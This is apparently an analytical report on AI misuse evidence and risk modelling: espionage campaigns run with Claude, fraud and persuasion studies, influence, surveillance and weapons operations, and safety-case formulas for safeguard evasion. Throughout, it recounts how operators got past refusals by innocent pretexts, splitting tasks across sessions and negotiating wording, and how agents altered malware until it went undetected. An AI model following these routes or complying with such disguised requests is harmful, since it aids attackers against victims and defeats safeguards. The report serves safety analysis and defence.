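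BleepingComputer reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont argued the operational impact should be about zero, because existing detection systems would probably recognise the open-source tools the group used. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on such tools, but concludes that the method can spread quickly because attackers need no special tools. Both can be right, since familiar tools are easier to detect only if an organisation monitors for them, and an agent can target many organisations that don't.

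Anthropic damaged its own case with an error in its public summary, which first claimed thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That rate is still too fast for a person but much less extraordinary.

The critics' doubts didn't prove that the campaign was invented. SC Media noted that victims may need to finish their own investigations before speaking, and that governments are careful about naming attackers. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, found respected experts who disagreed with the critics and treated the report as a warning to invest in defence. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has since listed GTG-1002 as a campaign. Its summary closely follows Anthropic's, so the listing is better evidence that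 the account has gained acceptance than that its details are correct. The 80–90% figure comes only from Anthropic.

### The GTG-20006 operations

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of these complaints. It includes indicators of compromise for several groups, including GTG-20006, a Russian-linked espionage operation. Anthropic says the group's identity is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name security companies use for Russian state hackers. Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July.

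GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage. It helped research targets, set up the websites and emails that tricked people into giving access, and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also ran some commands on victims' systems. Human operators chose the targets, directed the intrusions and adjusted the written instructions that controlled the automated work. Anthropic doesn't explain how the operators got Claude to cooperate, but many of the tasks, such as setting up a website or sorting files, would look ordinary on their own.

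The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let them reach guests' devices.

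GTG-20006's most important use of AI may have been to rebuild its malicious software. It had agents check whether security products recognised its tools, and modify the tools until they went undetected. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise a tool, because the attacker has to change or replace it. Anthropic argues that automating this work shifts the burden back to defenders and that attackers can outpace detection, "at least in theory". The approach works best against defences that look for known files, and does less to hide unusual behaviour after a break-in, such as an account suddenly copying thousands of emails.

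### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual campaigns may be exceptional, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares each account's activity with MITRE's catalogue.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in. The study doesn't establish whether the others did that work themselves or never got into a network. It also gives no overall count of successful attacks and doesn't analyse how the account holders deceived Claude's safeguards.

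Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, covering the person's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. They added the components because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. As a result, someone who builds working malicious software but hasn't yet attacked anyone still gets a substantial score. Adding the components is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the score isn't a probability of harm, and an account that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

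The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could in principle explain everything. The odds that an account in the sample was at medium risk or above rose by a factor of

$$\frac{0.56/0.44}{0.33/0.67} \approx 2.6$$

If Anthropic had become 2.6 times better at catching higher-risk users relative to lower-risk ones, the share would have risen this much without any change in what attackers did. The types of request shifted somewhat towards work inside a victim's network, which is some evidence of a real change. But the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had enough detail about, so it can't show how common such misuse is or how fast it is growing.

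Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that skill was a poor guide to how many techniques accounts used with Claude. The least-skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This fits the idea that models let beginners attempt a wider range of work, but it doesn't show that their attempts succeeded.

### Would these attackers have succeeded anyway?

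Anthropic claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One of its best examples is a French-speaking activist who worked alone in spring 2026, targeting 42 organisations connected with European politics and breaching at least 14. Anthropic says a campaign of this kind would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

That may be right, but it is an expert's estimate of something nobody observed. Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled the activist was without Claude. Two members of another operation were undergraduates, but they were hardly beginners, since they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

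The missing comparison matters even more for states. Suppose a group breaks into five of 30 targets with a model's help. Without the model, it might have broken into none, or into the same five over six months instead of two weeks. Anthropic would see the same conversations in either case, so it couldn't tell from them whether the model made the break-ins possible or only faster. Russian and Chinese state groups were breaking into government systems long before they had language models, so they are more likely to gain speed and volume than new abilities.

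Detected cases can overstate or understate the threat. Anthropic selects notable cases, which makes misuse look more serious than it usually is, but attackers who avoided detection or ran an open-weight model on their own computers are missing. All the campaigns described here also used models below Anthropic's strongest class, so they don't show what an attacker could do with the abilities AISI measured in December.

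The company has mixed incentives, because a dramatic report advertises its model's power and its investigators' vigilance but also reveals that spies used its product. Outsiders could test the claims better if they could compare how fast the same group worked before and after it adopted AI, for example by measuring how quickly it replaced tools that defenders had learned to recognise.

For now, the campaigns are good evidence that models save experienced attackers labour. The claim that models give novices new abilities depends more on RAND's test with agents, which covered systems that nobody was defending.

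### The balance between attackers and defenders

GPT-6.2 Astra found a route through the Zero Energy network for $168. The owner of a similar network could run the same kind of test for the same amount and close the route. AISI tried a similar test on its own cloud systems and reports that every model it used found weaknesses worth fixing.

But the owner has to close every route, while an attacker needs only one. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the strongest AI for all their systems if it still needs a lot of computing power. At Zero Energy's price of $168 per network, checking a thousand networks once would cost $168,000, but an attacker could pick one and pay only $168.

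Defenders also have to act on what they find. Suppose attackers need ten days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs 14 days to install the fix, leaving it exposed for four days. If AI halves both times, the exposure falls to two days. But if AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital's only to ten, because staff have to test the fix and schedule an interruption, the exposure rises to nine days. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't be repaired.

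Guru and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can use it to find flaws before they release new software. This is plausible for new code, but many organisations will keep running old code for years, so the transition could be dangerous even if defenders eventually benefit more.

Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest models. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, through a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. The length of the head start depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In 2025 their cyber abilities trailed those of the best models by six to ten months. AISI has since found a smaller gap,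 though it cautions that open-weight developers may not match the more recent jumps as quickly.

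## Fraud, influence operations and attack planning

Fraudsters and propagandists need many cheap messages in fluent English or Bengali, and rarely need an answer that only an expert could give. A model can therefore add to fraud and propaganda without teaching anyone anything, and the uplift is mainly lower cost and higher volume.

### What cheaper messages buy

Suppose a gang spends $10,000 on a scam, contacting each target costs $1, and one target in 500 pays. The gang reaches 10,000 people and finds 20 victims. If a model cuts the cost per target to 10 cents and the success rate stays the same, the same budget reaches 100,000 people and finds 200 victims. With a budget $B$, a cost per target $c$ and a success rate $s$, the number of victims is

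$$V = \min\left(\frac{Bs}{c},\, M\right)$$

where $M$ is the most victims the gang can handle for other reasons, such as moving the money. If the gang's bank accounts can take payments from only 50 people before the banks close them, the tenfold saving raises the number of victims from 20 to 50, not 200.

The saving may also be smaller than tenfold. If writing is half the cost per target, and phone numbers and fake profiles are the other half, a model that writes for free lets the gang reach only twice as many targets for the same money.

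But cheaper attempts also make more targets worth pursuing. If a victim loses $1,000 on average, a $1 attempt pays off when the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000, and a 10-cent attempt when it is above 1 in 10,000. Anthropic describes this shift in cybercrime, where automation makes previously marginal targets viable. As attackers pursue these less promising targets, the average success rate can fall while the number of victims rises.

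### AISI's test of help with fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much useful information models give to fraudsters. The researchers, who work at AISI, took advice from police and policy officials in choosing three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They wrote a version of each for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group.

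The researchers divided each fraud into six stages, from planning to reaching more targets, and wrote a question and a follow-up for each stage. They wrote two versions of these 12 prompts, one openly criminal and one that asked for the same information under an innocent pretext. The prompts stayed the same whatever a model answered, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the wording.

Experts also helped write two six-point scales. On both, 1 means a refusal or no response. For "actionability", 2 means generic information, 4 means material ready for use, and 6 means a tool that carries out tasks with minimal human direction. For "information access", 2 means roughly what a basic web search would give, and 4 means detailed guidance with troubleshooting. GPT-4.1 graded the responses. On actionability, it agreed with human experts somewhat less than the experts agreed with each other.

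The 14 models, from 2024 and 2025, included Claude Opus 4.1, o4-mini, Grok 4 and several from Mistral. Two were "uncensored" open-weight models, retrained to remove their safeguards. Over 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2 on actionability and 67.5% did so on information access. Only 5.6% contained material that was ready to use or better. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models gave limited help with fraud. Still, nearly a third of responses organised information better than the experts thought a manual search would.

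The innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access, while simple jailbreak instructions had no measurable effect. The pretext had the largest effect for identity theft, where the questions were more technical. It had less effect for the other two frauds, because legitimate requests for persuasive messages are harder to distinguish from harmful ones.

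The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, says the most helpful responses came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures suggest a smaller role for the two uncensored models. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their responses but supplied only about one in 15 of all responses, so they account for roughly a quarter of the ready-to-use material. The rest came from models that had not been retrained to be uncensored.

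An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest actionability score. With the innocent pretext it averaged 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fraudster whom Claude refuses can switch to the small model. The study tested only low-effort bypasses, so it can't show how much more a successful jailbreak of Claude would help.

The study also had no control group that searched the web, and it left out the fake images and videos that feature in much AI-related fraud. Most importantly, it scored the quality of each response, so it would not measure the benefit of producing thousands of responses cheaply.

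### A dating network run on Claude

A network of more than 20 dating apps that Anthropic shut down shows that benefit. A Chinese app studio advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude played more than 4,700 of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. If a person wrote one message a minute for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to send that many.

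The studio still needed paid workers, to whom about a quarter of the profiles belonged. They made the video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the apps were genuine. The studio also had to get the apps past app store reviewers and collect payments. Because messages now cost little to produce, these other tasks limited its growth.

The studio didn't have to defeat any refusals, because its instructions passed for those of an ordinary companion app.

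### AI against expert persuaders

Fraud and propaganda also depend on how convincing the messages are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of models and people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

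The human persuaders included world debating champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the models moved it:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
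| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Models limited to human length and speed no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, so a propagandist gains little by making sure that a model's claims are true.

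In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, just over three times the 7 pence increase achieved by professional fundraisers. That ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, but Claude's lead of about 15 pence is well established.

None of this is evidence about bypasses. Arguing for a policy or a charity is a legitimate request that safeguards aren't meant to block.

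### From an experiment to a population

The participants were paid to take part and typically talked for 14 minutes, but a real campaign has to find people and hold their attention. Suppose it contacts a million voters and 1% of them have a similar conversation. A shift of 12.9 points among those 10,000 people moves average opinion across the million by only 0.13 points.

The models' effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the models' effect, but the study didn't test this.

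It is also unclear whether a campaign can make up for limited reach by tailoring its messages to each person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

### Nine influence operations

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that used Claude. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, where 1 means content stayed within one community on one platform and 6 is the highest level of public exposure.

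| Operation | What Claude produced | Reach | Refusals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 | Yes, for the most aggressive request |
| French advertising agency's network of fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 | No |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | Voter targeting and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 | Yes, several |
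| Russian state-media desks | Articles and broadcast text | Not rated | No |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | 3 | No |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 | No |
| Iranian opposition network | Live conversations in the name of a real activist | 2 | No |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 | No |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports and testimony for a UN session | 3 | No |

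How much an operation published was a poor guide to how many people it reached. The French agency published thousands of articles on about 70 websites, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. The Central African campaign had the highest rating because it already had an FM radio station. These results are consistent with distribution limiting influence more than writing does, although some operations may have scored low only because Anthropic stopped them early.

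The report mentions no refusals in seven of the nine cases. Some refusals may have gone unreported, but most of the work was rewriting articles, planning campaigns and drafting posts, which journalists and marketers also ask for. An operator tied to Russian state media simply told Claude to remove its warnings that some claims were unverified.

The operator of the Malaysian platform had to get around Claude's safeguards for some requests. When Claude recognised one document as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording to keep building the same capability. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants. Naming them could have exposed them to action by the security forces. The operator switched to quoting anonymous sources, so the refusal removed the most dangerous part of the request but didn't stop the campaign.

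### Surveillance

A government that wants to watch dissidents needs engineers to build its systems and analysts to interpret the results, and Anthropic found that Claude had been used for both. In Mali, one consultant used it to build the state intelligence service a platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic's report mentions no refusals in this case, and much of the work would have resembled ordinary software engineering.

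The same is true of a Chinese operation in which one person did the work of a team, compiling files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures.

In other cases, Claude refused the most explicit requests. It declined to write a weekly report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". It also refused when two Iranian units asked for profiles of people or for propaganda, but it still built many of their surveillance tools.

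One operation gained a new ability as well as volume. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to recruit informants among people in Syria with possible access to Uyghur armed groups. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived, which would otherwise have required an interpreter. It declined requests for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas.

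### Weapons and targeting

Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, and in four of them Claude helped develop software for the weapons themselves. The groups involved already had relevant expertise and hardware, so Claude mainly did work that programmers would otherwise have done.

A group in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude as a small engineering team for its missile programmes. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group got others through by hiding the purpose of the work and splitting it across sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Diagnosing failures faster could help such a group more than any single answer, because it shortens the time between tests.

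A freelance team in Russia worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. A Chinese group drafted specifications for an anti-torpedo system while posing as a US defence manufacturer. Another wrote software that ranks an opponent's air defences as targets, and changed the software's default scenario to 12 sites in Taiwan. Anthropic says the groups developing weapons split their work to conceal its nature, but reports specific refusals only in the Yemeni case.

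The other two cases involved even less disguise. A Russian buyer used Claude to write to suppliers and plan ways around European export controls, and a Chinese analyst collected public information on foreign microwave weapons. Each of the buyer's requests looked mundane. Many of the requests in a separate, Iranian-linked case probably did too. In that case, Claude helped compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public photographs, ship signals and other open sources.

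The six weapons cases come from China, Russia and Yemen, so they do not support reports that members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, were trained to bypass AI safeguards.

### Detecting patterns

Refusals work best when the purpose of a request is clear. In another Iranian operation, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests for hacking tools, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user later broke the work into smaller tasks. Training Claude to refuse all ten requests would not have fixed this, because the smaller tasks looked like ordinary web development.

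The French agency's network was easier to recognise from its websites taken together than from any single request to rewrite an article. The sites shared infrastructure, and on one day in September 2025 they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

A detector that flagged every batch of 50 casual-sounding posts would also catch marketers, since the Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. Anthropic found that operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African one after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic can't see where content goes after it leaves its service, so it depends on others to find out.

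Operators also spread out the evidence of their activity. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts, and the dating network bought access through resellers. Even when a developer connects the accounts, it may be too late to stop the harm. The Malian surveillance platform runs on local computers with its own language model, so banning the consultant ended the use of Claude to work on the software but did not shut the platform down.

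## Combining the evidence into an estimate of risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model may know that specialists need six hours to jailbreak it and that novices do better work with its help. The developer can't tell from either fact how much harm to expect, and the two are measured in different units. The 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues combines such evidence by expressing it in attackers' time. In their model, safeguards reduce risk because attackers spend time getting past them that they could have spent on the attack.

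### From red-team results to evasion costs

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that covers one misuse pathway, with requests for each stage in the proportion a real attacker would need. Red-teamers try to get the model with safeguards to fulfil the requests, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards). An evasion-cost curve plots the number of requests a red-teamer has got the model to fulfil against the time spent evading safeguards.

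The shape of the curve of requests fulfilled against days spent matters as well as its end point. Suppose one red-teamer needs a new trick for every request, at three days each, and fulfils 20 requests in 60 days. Another fulfils none for 60 days, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils all 20 at once. The first has had answers to work with since the third day. The second had to wait, but can now share the jailbreak with other people, who can then bypass the safeguards with almost no effort.

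Some safeguards, such as account bans, are hard to include in a single test. Banned red-teamers would spend most of their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore let them keep their accounts, but tell them when they would have lost one and add the time they would have needed to replace it. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use.

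The test needs a separate adjustment for patching, because the hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests fulfilled before the next update, while a real attacker might be able to use only a few answers a day. The test therefore also triggers an update after every three fulfilled requests, a number based on experts' judgement of how many answers a novice could use in a day.

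FAR.AI measures evasion cost in money. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it used random search to look for universal jailbreaks and, where it found none, calculated a statistical lower bound on the cost. A developer could convert this cost into time, but the conversion would depend on how much money and free time the attacker has.

### The formula

The developer also needs to know how an attacker's chance of success grows with time and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Expected harm per year is then

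$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $A$ is the scenario: no model, the unprotected model or the safeguarded model. $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, and $D$ is the expected harm from each success. $p_A(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time $t$ on it, and $f(t)$ is the probability density of the time attackers are willing to spend. The uplift from the safeguarded model is

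$$U = R(\text{safeguarded}) - R(\text{no model})$$

The published formula for the no-model risk mistakenly uses the unprotected model's curve. It should use the curve without a model, according to the paper's definitions.

The curve for the safeguarded model comes from shifting the unprotected model's curve to the right:

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

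$r$ is the number of requests the attacker has made, $Q$ is the number they would make per month with the unprotected model, and $E(r)$ is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but $E(r)$ months later.

This assumes that a jailbroken model is as useful as an unprotected one. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested this with 28 jailbreaks and five biology benchmarks on five Claude models. More capable models lost less of their ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. The study covered only one family of models and used harmless questions, but it is a good reason not to assume that bypassing safeguards makes a model's answers much less useful.

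### A worked example

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. Most attackers give up after a month, and a few persist for six. The safeguards cost every attacker two months before the model gives any help. The numbers are fictional:

| Share of attackers | Give up after | Success without a model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the safeguarded model |
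|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 month | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 30% | 3 months | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 6 months | 3% | 12% | 7% |

The last column follows from the one before it, given that bypassing the safeguards takes two months. Attackers who give up after one month never get past the safeguards. Those with three months have one month left, so they have the same chance as someone who uses an unprotected model for one month. Those with six months have four left, so their chance is 7%, the same as for someone who uses an unprotected model for four months.

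With three groups of attackers, the integral becomes a sum:

$$R(\text{no model}) = 10 \times 1{,}000 \times (0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.03) = 60$$

$$R(\text{unprotected}) = 10 \times 1{,}000 \times (0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.12) = 330$$

$$R(\text{safeguarded}) = 10 \times 1{,}000 \times (0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.07) = 100$$

The safeguards cut uplift from 270 units a year to 40. Of the remaining 100 units of risk, 70 come from the most patient tenth of attackers. An error in estimating how many people would persist for six months therefore matters more than an error about the majority who soon give up. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no time to use, the risk returns to 330 and the uplift to 270.

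### When the formula gives negative uplift

If the safeguards delay attackers by five months, only the attackers with six months get any help from the model, and they have one month left to use it. The formula then gives a risk of 10 × 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10 units. This is 50 units below the risk with no model, as if releasing the model had reduced the risk.

The formula gives this result because it assumes that attackers never abandon the model. Under that assumption, someone with three months would spend them all on failed jailbreaks, despite having a 1% chance of success without the model. A few attackers might do this, but a developer shouldn't count on it. The table below compares the formula with a version in which attackers choose the route with the better chance of success. It assumes that success with the unprotected model rises in a straight line between the points given above.

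| Evasion cost | Risk by the formula | Uplift by the formula | Uplift if attackers take the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 270 | 270 |
| 1 month | 185 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 months | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 months | 50 | −10 | 20 |
| 5 months | 10 | −50 | 0 |

In the row for three months, the model still helps the most patient attackers, but the formula offsets that help by including losses for people who would in practice have avoided them by no longer using the model. A developer that relied on the formula would report no uplift when there was some.

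Using the average time attackers need to evade safeguards can also give the wrong uplift. Suppose half the attackers know a working jailbreak and the other half need four months to find one. The average is two months, for which the table gives an uplift of 40. But half the attackers get the full uplift of 270 and the rest get none, so the average uplift is 135. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by using a probability distribution for the evasion time.

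*AI Security Leaderboard* warns that attackers who give up on one model can also look for another. If a comparable model with weak safeguards is already available, the risk without the new model is higher than 60 and the new model's uplift is smaller.

### The claims in the safety case

The estimate becomes part of a safety case when the developer sets a threshold and claims that the model does not raise expected harm above it. With a threshold of 50 units of uplift, the example would pass if evasion took two months and fail if it took one. Clymer and colleagues divide the rest of the argument into narrower claims.

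One claim is that the model can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along a single, known pathway. Experts judge this from tests of the model's dangerous abilities. If the model also helps skilled teams, or helps novices with a second pathway, the developer needs a separate argument for each. The claim would be hard to defend for the newest models, since Anthropic is now less certain about skilled teams than about novices.

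Another claim is that the evaluation doesn't underestimate the risk. For this to hold, the requests must represent what attackers would ask, and the safeguards in the test can't be stronger than those on the product. The red-teamers must be at least as capable and motivated as the novices they stand in for, and the model must behave in the test as it does in public use. The inputs to the uplift formula must also be conservative. Clymer and colleagues offer expert assessment as evidence for those inputs, so the most mathematical part of the argument depends heavily on judgement.

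The developer also has to show that it will correct a dangerous deployment within a month and that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence in the example that they will stay is the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. This is too narrow because safeguards can be missing without an outsider removing them, as happened when Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractor platforms for about 11 months. A real safety case would need regular checks that the safeguards cover all the traffic.

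Developers' published policies have been less explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on advance proof that its safeguards would be sufficient. The framework lists tests, such as expert red-teaming, without committing OpenAI to run them, and leaves the decision to the company's Safety Advisory Group. A numerical safety case would still require judgement, but critics could see which number they disagreed with.

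### A sudden universal jailbreak

New jailbreaks can make a risk estimate outdated after release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the safety case, adds that more people will look for them over time. The developer therefore keeps testing and commits to act before the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. It can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

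To test whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Attackers start their projects on random days, until a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Those who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone using the unprotected model. Risk then rises quickly and settles at a higher level. In the published example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month acts at least two months before that happens.

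The three months come from example inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, although a widely publicised one might attract newcomers. A bigger problem is that the month begins only when the developer identifies the danger. If nobody notices the jailbreak for more than two months, even a prompt response comes too late. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 within days of Amazon's finding, so a developer can act quickly once someone has reported a problem.

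The formula assumes that a novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from making more. This is plausible for laboratory troubleshooting, where the next question depends on what has just gone wrong. It is less plausible for planning, where attackers could save most of the useful answers in an afternoon and work from them for months, even if their access is later restricted.

### Harms that need few answers or happen fast

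Safeguards delay an attacker most when the attack requires many answers. If getting each answer past the safeguards takes three days, an attack that needs 20 answers is delayed by two months, but one that needs a single answer is delayed by only three days. Few people willing to cause serious harm would give up over three days. Safeguards against single-answer attacks also have less room for failure in red-team tests, because one success by a red-teamer may be all that a real attacker needs.

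The formula also leaves out fast attacks, because the safety case defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work. If a universal jailbreak stays open for 30 days, an attacker can't finish a three-month project in that time but can carry out 15 attacks that take two days each. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open question.

Many cyberattacks fall into this category. GPT-6.2 Astra, running without safeguards, typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardened test network. If an attacker bypassed the safeguards and got similar results on a real network, a response within a month would be far too slow. A developer would have to stop the misuse as it happened, limit who can use the model, or show that the targets could withstand the attack.

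Cyberattacks also take many forms, so it is hard to write a representative set of requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If red-teamers can't get help with those, they probably can't get it with the rest. But a safeguard might block ordinary malicious software reliably and miss an unusual attack, so the developer needs evidence that the tasks it chose are the easiest to get past the safeguards.

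### Models that use real estimates

Other researchers have tried to replace fictional numbers with real ones. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given background, the share who could make a virus, the share who could overcome the other practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

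Righetti then supposes that a model enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Without safeguards, the number of people able to do it rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The chance grows proportionally less than the number of capable people because most of those added belong to groups he considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

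The 90% interval for the estimate of 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a roughly 250-fold range. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had seen Righetti's numbers before giving their own.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The researchers first estimated these values without AI, then asked how they would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular security tasks. Some of these tasks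 were at the limit of what the best AI models could do in October 2025, and others were harder.

Nine human experts made the estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

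Seven of the nine risk models showed higher risk with the AI of 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls in the other two partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so excluded some of the most damaging outcomes. No single factor explained all the increases. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and today's AI models are much more capable than those of October 2025. The method is still useful for locating disagreements, such as whether two experts differ about the number of attackers or about the damage.

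The various models treat safeguards very differently:

| Model | Harm covered | How safeguards enter |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Slow projects by novices | As a delay |
| Righetti | Epidemics caused by lone attackers | Left out of the main estimates |
| Murray and colleagues | Nine kinds of cyberattack | Left out, since determined attackers can get past them |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) | Any misuse pathway | As a multiplier for the type of release |

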